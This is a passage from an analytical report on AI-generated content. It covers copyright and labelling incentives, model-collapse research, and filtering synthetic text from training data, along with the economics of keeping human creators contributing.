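If denying copyright leads producers to hide their use of AI, a government could offer copyright to those who label it. The Beijing Internet Court took a step in this direction in *Li v. Liu* when it attached a disclosure condition to ownership. Wang and Turner Lee propose a new category of copyright for works that people make with AI, along with stronger disclosure requirements and better detection.

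A new category would reduce what a producer loses by disclosing, but it would have to preserve most of the value of full protection to make disclosure cheaper than hiding. In the example, disclosure costs $230 and hiding costs $100. If the new category preserved $100 of the $150 of protection, disclosure would still cost $130, and the producer would still hide. Disclosure would become cheaper only if the category preserved more than $130, or about 87% of full protection.

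Making full protection conditional on a label is a weak incentive when detection is unlikely, because a producer who hides AI use can claim ordinary copyright as a human author and keep it until somebody finds out. If there is no fine, a producer who gets caught loses only the $150 of protection and the $80 that buyers then take off the price. At a 2% chance of detection, hiding has an expected cost of less than $5, while the label costs $80. Without a fine, labeling would be the better choice financially only if the chance of detection exceeded about 35%.

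That is unrealistic for a web page but quite possible in a lawsuit. A defendant accused of copying an AI image has good reason to ask how the plaintiff made it, and Chinese courts now expect complete generation records. A company that licenses characters and expects to sue imitators would probably accept the label, while a content farm that never sues would leave its articles unlabeled.

Compulsory registration would sort producers in a similar way. The U.S. Copyright Office has charged $65 for a standard online application, which is trivial for a film character but would cost a content farm publishing 1,000 articles a day $65,000 daily. Developers could also use the public register as a reliable list of AI works when filtering training data, but it would omit works that weren't worth the fee.

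The Berne Convention limits laws that make copyright depend on an AI label, because members cannot make copyright in foreign works depend on a formality such as registration or a notice. A country could avoid this problem by creating a separate right for AI outputs, as Ukraine did, and making that right depend on a label. Producers could then label their work and get the weaker right, or omit the label and falsely claim ordinary copyright. They would have little reason to label unless the false claim carried a real risk.

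Conditional protection would also let AI works earn more, which would encourage people to make more of them. A labelling law with an enforced fine does not have this side effect. It can also reach producers who do not want copyright, provided that platforms keep the labels and someone checks for them.

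## What synthetic content does to models trained on it

Few AI-generated pages carry a label that survives long enough for developers to use, so developers collect AI text with the rest of the web and train new models on it. Researchers warned in 2023 that this could lead to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose accuracy or variety. The mathematics behind the warning is correct, but the outcome depends on whether developers keep the older data, how fast the total amount of data grows and whether anyone checks the synthetic text before training on it.

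### From web page to training data

A language model does most of its early learning in a stage called pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text.

To turn web pages into pretraining data, a developer first needs a collection of pages. A crawler can gather them by following links, but many developers start from the pages that Common Crawl has already saved. Software extracts the main text and usually discards any metadata that would identify AI content. A deduplication program deletes pages that match, or nearly match, others in the collection. A quality filter scores the remaining pages, and the developer keeps those above a threshold. Finally, the developer mixes these pages with books, code, licensed material and often synthetic text.

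AI text can get through both crawling and deduplication. Crawlers do not check who wrote a page, and deduplication catches a copied article but not a new paraphrase of it. Even aggressive deduplication leaves near-duplicates and paraphrased templates behind, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026).

Quality filters may even favour AI text, because developers often use language models to teach a filter what good writing looks like. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes two common methods. The filter for DCLM, an open training collection, learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from text written by a language model, which served as the good examples. For FineWeb-Edu, another open collection, a Llama model scored pages for educational value and the filter learned to imitate its scores. *GneissWeb* (2025), a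 recipe for preparing web data, used 200,000 good examples, 190,000 of them written by the model Mixtral. A filter trained in this way will probably score a tidy AI article highly and may give a low score to an awkward but original page by a person.

Researchers have tested whether deliberately planted junk gets into training data. Website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in a maze of machine-made pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for these pages in FineWeb, a public training collection made from Common Crawl's archives. Common Crawl had saved 36 of them in the two crawls the researchers scanned, and one had reached FineWeb. Defective code got through much more easily. The filters used for StarCoder2, a family of coding models, let through 93.6% of the code from another anti-crawler tool, Poison Fountain, although about two thirds of the audited samples had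 defects. Such filters can reject gibberish, but they cannot tell whether a fluent text is correct, and modern AI articles are nearly always fluent.

### A worked example of collapse

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is one of the simplest models that can generate data. Two numbers describe it, the mean (its centre) and the variance (its spread). Suppose a researcher fits a normal distribution to the heights of 100 people and draws 100 artificial heights from it. The researcher then fits a new curve to the artificial heights, draws 100 more from that, and repeats the process.

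The usual fit sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This comes out slightly too small, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples, the expected result is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 0.99 of it when n is 100. After 100 rounds the expected variance is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37% of the original.

Rare values disappear first. In the original population, about 4.6% of people are more than two standard deviations from the average height. If the variance falls to 37% and the mean stays the same, only about 0.1% of the artificial heights are that extreme. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this loss of rare cases early model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* paper that made the term "model collapse" widely known. In late model collapse,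 the output hardly resembles the original data.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Each round multiplies it by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves it 1% lower. In the corrected example, half of all attempts would have less than about 36% of the variance left after 100 rounds, while a few attempts with very large variances would keep the average at 100%. The mean also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from that of the curve it came from and nothing corrects the difference.

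The result is very different if the researcher keeps old data or adds new measurements. The table uses the uncorrected fit.

| Data used for each new fit | Expected variance after 100 rounds | Typical shift of the mean, in original standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest 100 artificial heights | 37% | 0.8 |
| Only the newest artificial heights, with 100 more of them each round | 95% | 0.2 |
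| The newest 90 artificial heights and 10 new real ones | 95% | 0.2 |
| All heights so far, including the original 100 | 98% | 0.1 |

Adding 100 more artificial heights each round slows the loss but does not stop it, and the expected variance would fall to 87% after a million rounds. Ten new real measurements per round do better over time, because the expected variance settles at about 95%. If the number of artificial heights doubled every round, the expected variance would never fall below 98%. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis in mathematics, Ott (2025) proves more generally that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in use.

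Keeping all the earlier data limits the damage because each new batch is a smaller share of the collection. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the collection, so its random error adds only a hundredth as much to the squared error of the mean as the first batch's did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches π²/6, so the squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first fit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), by Apratim Dey and David Donoho, extends this limit to a much wider range of statistical models.

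### Experiments that replace or keep the data

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models under the harshest condition, in which each model after the first is trained only on its predecessor's output. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles (fine-tuning continues a model's training). The fine-tuned model then generated a data set of the same size for the next model, and so on. Perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the second model in the chain mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

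In another version of the experiment, a random 10% of the original articles stayed in the training data at every step, and performance fell only slightly. The ten real measurements had a similar effect in the heights example. Shumailov and colleagues also generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording and so probably made rare expressions disappear faster than they would in ordinary use.

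Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of stories as large as the original. Error on the test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

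Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether the larger amount of data explained this by training some models on only synthetic stories, but as many of them as the accumulating collection contained. These models still got worse, though more slowly, as the second row of the table above shows. In an image experiment, however, a model trained on photographs of celebrities got slightly worse even when the old photographs stayed in the data. The faces it generated still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer had details such as glasses.

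The children's stories are an imperfect substitute for human writing because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them. They also use simple language and contain few of the rare cases that collapse removes first. The experiment is good evidence that keeping old data prevents runaway errors, but weak evidence about how much unusual material survives.

Keeping all the data also makes each training run longer, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to train on a sample of it. The human share of that sample shrinks as synthetic text accumulates. *Collapse or Thrive*, a study by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, tested this case along with full replacement and full accumulation. With sampling, error appeared to level off, although nobody had proved that it must.

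### Why the findings seem to conflict

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* found that collapse is avoidable, and six months later another paper reported that even 1% synthetic data can cause it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. When examples are plentiful, its error on real data is approximately

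σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of weights the model has to learn and σ² is the random noise in the data. The share of synthetic examples is p, and c² measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data departs from the real one.

More data shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose σ² and c² both equal 1. With 1% synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001, so extra data stop helping much once the developer has about 10,000 examples per weight. If a third of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.11, and the developer reaches that point at about nine examples per weight. Perfect synthetic data, with c² equal to 0, would do no harm in any proportion.

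Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data that differ in distribution from the real data used for testing. An outdated human article would also qualify, so their result describes the harm of training on mismatched data in general, not only AI text. Their tests on language models covered only simple stories, which were also machine-written. Adding synthetic stories in those tests slowed the gains from more data, and Dohmatob and colleagues expected the gains to eventually plateau.

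The two papers are compatible because they compare the models with different baselines. In the heights example, keeping all the data holds the squared error of the mean to at most 1.64 times its starting level. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say that collapse has not occurred, because the error stays bounded. But if every batch had consisted of real measurements, the squared error after 100 rounds would have been a hundredth of its starting level. Dohmatob and colleagues use real data as their baseline, and by that standard nearly all the benefit of collecting more data has been lost.

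In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some papers use the term for error that grows without limit, while others use it for any increase in error, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented material. In one case, a measure of an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while another said it showed that collapse had been avoided.

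Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because developers keep old data, add more and filter it better over time. They do expect models to lose some rare material, but cannot say how much. They also point out that total collapse would be slow in theory. Even if each model learned only from the last, the expected number of generations before a simple model could produce only one outcome is proportional to the size of the data set. Two of them had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they were partly judging their own side of the dispute. Their warning about rare material deserves more weight because it goes against that interest.

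Training datasets have grown quickly in practice. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first of its Llama models, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. This growth protects against random sampling errors, which dominate the heights example, but not against mistakes that the synthetic data share. A false date repeated on thousands of pages, for example, does not cancel out. The formula from *Strong Model Collapse* describes these shared mistakes.

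### Evidence from real web text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published experiment on mixtures of web and synthetic text. The team, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The web text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. The synthetic text came from a small model, Mistral 7B, which either rewrote web pages or wrote textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

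When rewritten pages made up a third of the mixture, models with a large data budget needed only a fifth to a tenth as much data to reach the same error on real text. Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than those trained only on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks outperformed plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did worse, and textbooks alone did much worse. Kang and colleagues describe these results as mixed evidence on model collapse.

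These results cover a single generation, so they cannot show whether errors would build up over successive generations. Part of the gain from rewriting may come from cleaning up messy pages, which a good quality filter would do anyway. Larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic data less well than smaller ones, and the largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the best commercial models.

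Experiments in 2026 have tested several generations of models or included realistic uncertainty, but at a small scale. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) ran 192 chains of GPT-2 models on Wikipedia and Shakespeare. The damage rose with the share of synthetic text, and the proportion of distinct word pairs in the models' output fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Using synthetic text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the training text was synthetic, but not when half of it was. This suggests that the share of synthetic text matters more than how many models wrote it.

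*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) repeated the exercise with 5,000 radiology reports and found the effects named in its title. Losing rare cases matters most in medical text, because a model may seldom see an uncommon disease even in real reports. The decline would probably be slower on the web at large, which has far more text and many more sources.

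No published experiment appears to have repeated full pretraining over many generations on current web crawls at the scale of a commercial model. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, call existing studies fragmented and are building software to make repeated large-scale tests comparable.

Between 2022 and August 2026, AI text grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of crawlable pages, yet each generation of leading AI models was more capable than the last. This rules out the popular forecast that even small amounts of AI text on the web would ruin later models. It does not show that AI text is harmless, because models trained on cleaner recent text might have been better still. Developers also spent more on computing, filtered their data more carefully and did much more training after the pretraining stage, which could have offset any harm.

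Outsiders cannot separate these causes. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining data, points out that knowing a developer used Common Crawl does not reveal how it selected the pages.

### Chosen synthetic data and accidental pollution

Some of the improvement came from synthetic data that developers made on purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on machine-written textbooks, and developers commonly use synthetic examples to teach models to follow instructions and solve problems step by step.

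A developer who makes synthetic data knows which model wrote each item, what it was asked to do and how much of the training data is synthetic, and can remove the synthetic data if results get worse. A developer who collects AI-written pages from the web knows none of this. The pages come from many models, some several years old, and a content farm may have published hundreds of versions of the same article to attract searches.

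Useful synthetic data also tend to contain information from outside the model that wrote them. Rewriting, for example, keeps the facts of a human document and changes the wording. *Recycling the Web* (2025) had a model improve web pages that quality filters had rejected, and training on an equal mixture of these and ordinary web pages gave better results overall. For computer code, *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) found that rewriting samples improved coding ability much more than having a model score them and discarding the low-scoring ones, though it took 22% more computing.

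Checking is another source of outside information. A computer can run a program to see whether it works or test whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In the heights example, someone with real measurements would reject artificial heights that do not fit. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) argues that training on verified synthetic data improves a model in the near term and converges in the long term. Verification is much harder for the biographies, product reviews and news stories that content farms typically publish.

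Developers who make their own data also benefit from keeping it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trained models on several rounds of rephrased and reformatted human text. Training only on the latest round lowered the study's main performance measure by 22%. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data.

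The usefulness of synthetic text for training depends on how people select and check it, so a careful AI article on a public website may be as useful as one that a developer commissioned. But the developer has no easy way to tell the careful article from a fluent one full of errors.

### How well developers can filter

Most AI text has no label, though labels would be the simplest way to filter it out. When a page does have one, the developer has to preserve it while extracting the text. Watermarks are better suited to automatic checking because the pattern is in the words themselves. But each company's software detects only its own pattern, so a developer would need working tools from all its rivals. Models that people run themselves also don't have to add a watermark.

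Detectors work without cooperation from whoever made the text. If a third of a collection is AI-written and a developer removes everything that Pangram's free detector flags, the AI share falls from 33% to 12% at the 73% catch rate and 1% false alarm rate seen on English pages. In the formula above, the lasting part of the error is proportional to the square of the AI share, so it falls by about 87%. This assumes that the AI text the detector misses is no worse than the text it catches.

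False alarms matter less when filtering training data than in copyright registration. A developer who loses 1% of human pages wrongs nobody and still has the other 99%. But the losses are uneven. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that scores whole collections instead of single documents. In tests on repetitive human writing, such as legal and clinical text, the detector raised four times as many false alarms as intended with a simple threshold, although a better method of setting the threshold brought the rate close to its target. A careless filter could therefore remove the specialised writing that makes a collection varied.

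Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing synthetic text improved models. In their small fine-tuning test, the contaminated text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and removing more text than was synthetic risked making the results worse. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) gives a more favorable account of detectors as filters, as its title suggests. The benefit of filtering probably depends on the number of model generations and the synthetic share, since one round of light contamination leaves little damage for a filter to fix.

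A more serious weakness is that detectors can perform poorly in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors on English pages, but ran only one of them on other languages because the other, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of AI texts in a multilingual test. Their main detector, the free version of Pangram, also missed most of the AI texts in that test. A developer who relied on these tools would have much cleaner data in English than in Swahili, for example, and the difference would do the most harm to languages with little human text online.

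Archives from before ChatGPT's release avoid nearly all of these problems, and researchers already use them as a reference for what people write without AI. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), for example, trained its detector only on human text written before November 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies already hold large collections from that time, so nobody needs to start saving them now.

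A model can learn grammar, history and most of science from an archive, but not who won an election in 2025 or how to use software released last month. *What Carries Forward?* cites experiments showing that the age of the training data affects a model's performance. The archive is also finite. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, developers have already exhausted the high-quality public text and must train models on the same documents more than once, which can harm the models.

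Studies of filtering have not yet caught up with the current web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used pages from before 2023 and notes that they probably contain little AI text. A filter that performed well on those pages was mainly separating good human writing from bad, and it could perform quite differently on pages that AI has polished.

Discarding everything published after 2022 would also waste a lot of human writing. Pew found signs of AI in about a third of dated English pages published since ChatGPT's launch, so people probably wrote roughly two thirds of them. A developer can recover much of this writing by choosing sources instead of judging individual pages. AI text is much less common on government and university websites than on commercial ones, and much less common on the best-connected websites than on obscure ones. But choosing this way favours official and popular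 material over personal sites and small forums, where much unusual human writing appears.

Shumailov and colleagues expected records of genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable as the web filled with AI text. Companies that run popular chatbots collect such records directly. A new developer who depends on public crawls lacks them and has to rely more on filters.

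## How the ownership rule feeds through to future training data

Developers pay to filter out AI text that other people put on the web. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one person's decision imposes on others without compensating them. A change in the ownership rule can raise or lower this cost by changing how much unlabelled AI content people publish. It can also change how many people still make the human work that developers want.

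### A cost the producer does not pay

Suppose a content farm publishes an article that it generated for one cent and that earns two cents. If a developer later mistakes the article for human writing and trains on it, the developer and its customers bear the loss. Developers couldn't recover this loss from the farm, because the damage from a single article is too small to trace. Labeling the article as AI-generated would help every developer who crawls the page, but the farm would gain nothing and would lose any readers the label put off.

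The damage from each extra article also depends on how much synthetic text is already in the training data. In the regression model from *Strong Model Collapse*, the lasting part of the error grows with the square of the synthetic share. With c² equal to 1, as in the earlier example, raising that share from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003 to the error, while raising it from 33% to 34% adds 0.0067, about 22 times as much.

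A developer that filters AI text out of a web crawl cleans only its own copy. If ten developers each spend $1 million filtering the same crawl, they spend $10 million in total and leave the public pages unchanged. They also have little reason to share the results, since clean data gives them an advantage over rivals. Watermarking has a similar problem, because the company that marks its model's output pays for the marking, while much of the benefit goes to competitors who can then filter that output.

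*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) traces the inefficiency to three sources: producers who ignore the pollution they cause, a platform that governs its content poorly, and damage to shared information. Copyright in outputs does not directly correct any of these. It gives the owner of an article a claim against people who copy it, but no one gains a claim against the owner for polluting shared information.

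### When developers need new human work

Yang and Zhang's model, which earlier showed how protection moves creators between working by hand and using AI, has a second period in which a developer trains a better model. It assumes that only good human pieces can improve the model. To raise quality from X₁ to X₂, the developer needs

Q = (1/k) × ln[(1 − X₁)/(1 − X₂)]

good human pieces per creator, where k measures how efficiently training uses them. Rearranged, the next model's quality is

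X₂ = 1 − (1 − X₁) × e^(−kQ)

so each additional batch of data closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a perfect model. When k is 5, a tenth of a good piece per creator closes about 39% of the gap.

In what Yang and Zhang call the data-abundant regime, the developer still has an unlimited stock of unused human work; their example is video generation. If training on that work is free, the next model reaches the maximum quality of 1 under any ownership rule. If the developer has to pay for data, stronger protection for AI outputs improves the next model, because creators who earn more from AI pieces will pay more for a better tool.

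In the data-scarce regime, existing training data has run out or become obsolete, so the developer depends on what people have just made. Yang and Zhang suggest text generation as an example. In their Proposition 12, where training is free, stronger copyright protection for AI output increases AI content and creators' income in the first period. It also lowers the quality of the next model, because people who switch to AI stop producing the work that model needs.

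The table continues the earlier worked example, with a starting quality of 0.4 and k equal to 5. The last column adds a payment of 0.2 for each good human piece the developer uses, a third of what such a piece earns from readers. It also assumes, as Yang and Zhang do in their charts, that the number of creators doubles in the second period.

| Strength of protection (φ) | Good human pieces per 100 creators, free training | Next quality, free training | Next quality, with payment |
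|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34.6 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 22.8 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

If training is free and AI outputs get full copyright protection, every creator uses AI, nobody makes new training data and the model does not improve. The payment for training brings 30 of every 100 creators back to working by hand, which raises the next model's quality to 0.83.

At φ = 0.3, however, the payment does harm. Creators earn little from AI pieces and will not pay much for a better tool, so the developer can afford only about a third of the human work on offer. If the payment rose to 0.35, the developer would buy nothing and quality would stay at 0.40. Yang and Zhang prove general versions of both effects. When the starting model is good enough, requiring payment leads to a next model at least as good as training without payment does (Proposition 10), and a high enough payment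 stops improvement (Proposition 11).

The effect of the ownership rule depends on the rule for training. In the United States, some leading scholars argue that most training is fair use. Yang and Zhang conclude that if that view prevails and new data are scarce, strong protection for AI outputs may make little sense, and a government that mainly wants better AI should keep protection low. If a government can set both rules, some protection improves AI development and total welfare, though a government that cares only about consumers would still choose very little protection.

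### If AI work can also train models

The assumption that only human work improves a model is too strong, since experiments have found that rewritten web pages and checked synthetic data can also help. Yang and Zhang make the assumption for simplicity and say their main insights hold as long as human work is more useful than AI work. The next table tests that claim by letting good AI pieces count towards training, with training free and everything else unchanged.

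| Strength of protection (φ) | AI pieces worth nothing for training | Worth half a human piece | Worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Full protection cuts the next model's quality by more than half in the first column but by only about 2% in the last. The remaining loss occurs because creators make fewer good pieces of any kind under full protection.

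Unfiltered AI work might also harm the model. If each good AI piece lowered the model's quality by a quarter of what a good human piece adds, the next model's quality would be 0.87, 0.73 and 0.40 at the three levels of protection. At the highest level, the developer would do better not to train on the new work. This case is closer to a crawl full of unlabelled pages, but Yang and Zhang rule it out by assuming that people can tell human and AI work apart.

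A stock of older data also weakens the result. If the developer still had half an unused human piece per creator, the model's next quality level with free training would be 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, even if AI pieces taught the model nothing. Yang and Zhang also leave out users' feedback and conversations, which they acknowledge can play an important role in training. The fall from 0.89 to 0.40 in the worked example is therefore an extreme case. The effect is most plausible for recent events, new styles and specialised subjects, where old archives are least useful.

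### Which kinds of work lose

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) ask when the damage to models outweighs the benefit of using them. In their game, two people work together and split the value of what they make equally. Each can work by hand, use AI at a lower cost, or do nothing. AI work is as valuable as human work when hardly anyone uses AI, but its value falls as use spreads. Over time, people copy the choices that have worked best for others.

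The result depends on whether people would do the task without AI and on how quickly heavy use degrades the AI. Someone who works by hand bears the whole cost but keeps only half the value, so people do the task without AI only if its value is more than twice the cost. In the paper's illustration, working by hand costs 2 and using AI costs 1.5. A human contribution is worth 4.5 in tasks people would do without AI and 3.5 in tasks they wouldn't. Universal AI use lowers the value of AI work by 0.4 if degradation is weak and by 2 if it is strong.

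| Would people do it without AI? | Degradation | Example from the paper | Long-run result | Change in welfare per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Weak | Automated transcription | Everyone uses AI | +1.60 |
| No | Strong | Personal websites | A quarter use AI, the rest do nothing | +0.38 |
| Yes | Weak | Support for medical diagnosis | Everyone uses AI | +0.10 |
| Yes | Strong | Fiction and journalism | Half use AI, half work by hand | −0.25 |

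Baumann and colleagues prove that the last case always ends in a loss. People keep switching to AI until its work is worth 1 less than human work. Each user then loses half of that difference, which equals the 0.5 they save in effort, and their partner loses the other half. Each use of AI therefore leaves the pair 0.5 worse off. The third case can also end in a loss. If universal use lowered the value of AI work by 0.8 instead of 0.4, welfare would fall by 0.30.

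In the paper's last case, welfare is highest when one person in eight uses AI, and is then slightly higher than with no AI. So the paper goes too far in concluding that, for any job worth leaving partly to people, society would be better off without generative AI. The loss comes from excessive use, so a limit would work better than a ban.

The game does not include copyright. Suppose owning AI outputs lets each user collect an extra 0.1 from other people. In the fiction and journalism case, the share of people using AI would rise from 50% to 60%, and the average loss would grow from 0.25 to 0.42. For personal websites, the extra income would draw in people who would otherwise do nothing.

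The strength of degradation is assumed, not measured. In the game, AI quality falls directly as current use rises, whereas real models have improved as AI text has spread. Baumann and colleagues point to habit as a different danger. Someone who gets used to AI for transcription may also use it for journalism, so a rule that looks harmless for one kind of work can cause losses in another.

### Whether people withhold their work

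These models assume that creators respond to what happens to their work. Two studies of online platforms found that they do, though the studies tested reactions to AI training rather than to ownership of outputs.

On 11 November 2022 the art site DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and made artists' work available for AI training by default, a setting it reversed two days later. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work is harder for a generator to replace. None of them used AI. After the launch, the digital artists posted about 21% fewer works a month than expected from the comparison group. A simpler statistical method gave a fall of 12%, which was not statistically significant. The estimates may be too small because they exclude artists who closed their accounts before Lin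 collected the data.

Many of the artists also posted on Instagram, where the number of works did not fall, so they seem to have withheld work from DeviantArt without making less of it. Lin found no sign that they held back their best pieces. Meanwhile, established artists who adopted AI posted 55% to 60% more works than before. Both changes raised the share of AI works on the site.

DeviantArt disputes that artists left in large numbers. According to Tubefilter (2026), one of its executives wrote in January 2026 that there had been no "mass exodus" and that the community had grown. Both accounts could be true, because a site can gain members while its earlier artists post less.

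The photography site Unsplash provides a cleaner test, because the change concerned training data alone. In summer 2020 it released a set of 25,000 nature photographs for training commercial AI. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, compared contributors whose pictures were in the set with similar contributors whose pictures were not. Those with pictures in the set cut their uploads by about 37%. The drop was 22% for people with one picture in the set and 45% for people with several, and it was larger among photographers who advertised themselves for hire. The drop also grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when image generators became widely known.

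Unsplash already let anyone use its pictures for free, even commercially, so these contributors had not lost any licence fees there. They were probably reacting to the prospect of competing with AI, or to feeling exploited by the site. Their posting on Instagram did not fall similarly, which again suggests that they were withholding pictures from Unsplash.

The pictures that affected contributors still uploaded were about 30% less novel, measured by how much their descriptions differed from those of existing pictures. Peukert and colleagues estimate that opening the whole catalogue to commercial AI would have cut new uploads by 39%, although they call it half in their introduction. The estimate assumes that all contributors would react like those in the set, whose pictures Unsplash's editors had picked for quality.

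Other evidence suggests that human work need not become worse or duller when people produce less of it. According to work that Peukert and colleagues cite, users of the programming site Stack Overflow contributed less after ChatGPT appeared, but the quality of their contributions improved. Kim and colleagues found that the illustrators on Pixiv most exposed to AI avoided the tags AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of franchises.

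A platform may not be able to undo the damage quickly. Lin cites a study of the Chinese art site LOFTER, where artists posted 40% to 50% less after the site added an image generator, and their posting did not recover when the site removed the tool.

### Why paying for data may discourage original work

Requiring payment for training could keep people contributing, but the price depends on who has bargaining power. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) studies a single AI company that buys work from many creators. Each work is an imperfect answer to a question that users might ask the AI. Creators can make their answers more accurate with effort, but conventional creators share habits and errors, while original creators do not.

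If the company may take everything free, creators in this model make no effort, because they have no other income. This overstates the effect for most real creators, who also sell to readers. Even under strict rights, where the company has to pay, creators make too little effort. Suppose a unit of an original creator's effort is worth 1 to the company, and a price of p persuades the creator to supply p units. The company earns p − p², which is highest when p is one half, so the creator supplies half a unit. Society would gain most from a full unit.

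Conventional creators come closer to their ideal effort, because the ideal is already low for people who repeat one another. In a large market made up only of such creators, each supplies about 79% of the ideal effort. The company's bargaining power reduces original creators' effort by more, which Dai and colleagues call the "originality penalty". The term does not mean that original creators receive a lower price per unit.

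In the model, conventional creators rely on AI more as it improves, so their work shares more of the same errors. If original creators leave because prices are too low, no amount of conventional work can make up for them. For illustration, if the shared errors have a variance of 1 and affect every conventional creator fully, the precision of the AI's answers could never exceed 1, however much data the company bought. If that variance also grew one for one with the AI's precision, the limit would fall to 0.62. Dai and colleagues call this effect the "curse of precision". It can occur even when the company continuously buys new human work, a case that a rule aimed only at fully synthetic content would miss.

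Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. It would pay creators a price for each unit of effort, plus a fixed sum that divides the gains according to what each creator contributes. The calculation assumes that the intermediary knows how original each creator is, and they admit that finding this out is a central difficulty. In the United States, creators would probably also need an antitrust exemption to bargain together.

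### Comparing the levers

Governments and platforms could act at several points in this chain. Some of the effects in the table are model predictions, and only the responses to training on DeviantArt and Unsplash were measured directly.

| Lever | Amount of AI content | Labels | Human work for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger rights in AI outputs | Rises where copying threatens income | Gives some producers less reason to hide AI use | Falls if training is free and data are scarce |
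| Payment for training | Small effect, through the price of AI tools | Rewards passing off AI work as human | Rises unless the price stops developers from buying |
| Subsidy for proven human work | Small direct effect | Rewards proof of human origin | Rises if the proof is reliable |
| Charge on each published item | Falls most where producers earn a little from every extra item | No direct effect | Easier to find, because there is less to filter |
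| Shared archive of human work | No direct effect | Records the origin of what it holds | Remains available to every developer |

Payment for training most directly affects the supply of human work, but private deals mostly reach large copyright owners. Yang and Zhang cite reports that OpenAI offered news publishers $1 million to $5 million a year. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) notes that separate negotiations may leave out many independent creators, and that the European Union has considered a statutory licence, which would give developers a legal right to use works for a set payment.

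*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) warns that payment can lead more people to stop working by hand. For example, payment could bring in more data, which would improve the AI. In the worked example at φ = 0.6, payment instead reduces displacement, because the developer recovers the payment by charging for its tool. In the next period, 11 creators in 100 work by hand, compared with 7 if training is free. The result could easily reverse if the developer had other revenue and kept the tool free.

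Any payment reserved for human work also gives people a reason to disguise AI work. In Yang and Zhang's example, a creator of skill 0.2 has a 32% chance of making a good piece with AI. Selling it to the developer as human work would bring in an expected 0.064, eight times the 0.008 that the creator gains from the piece at φ = 0.3. Anyone paying for human work therefore needs proof of where it came from, such as drafts, editing records or a publisher's guarantee.

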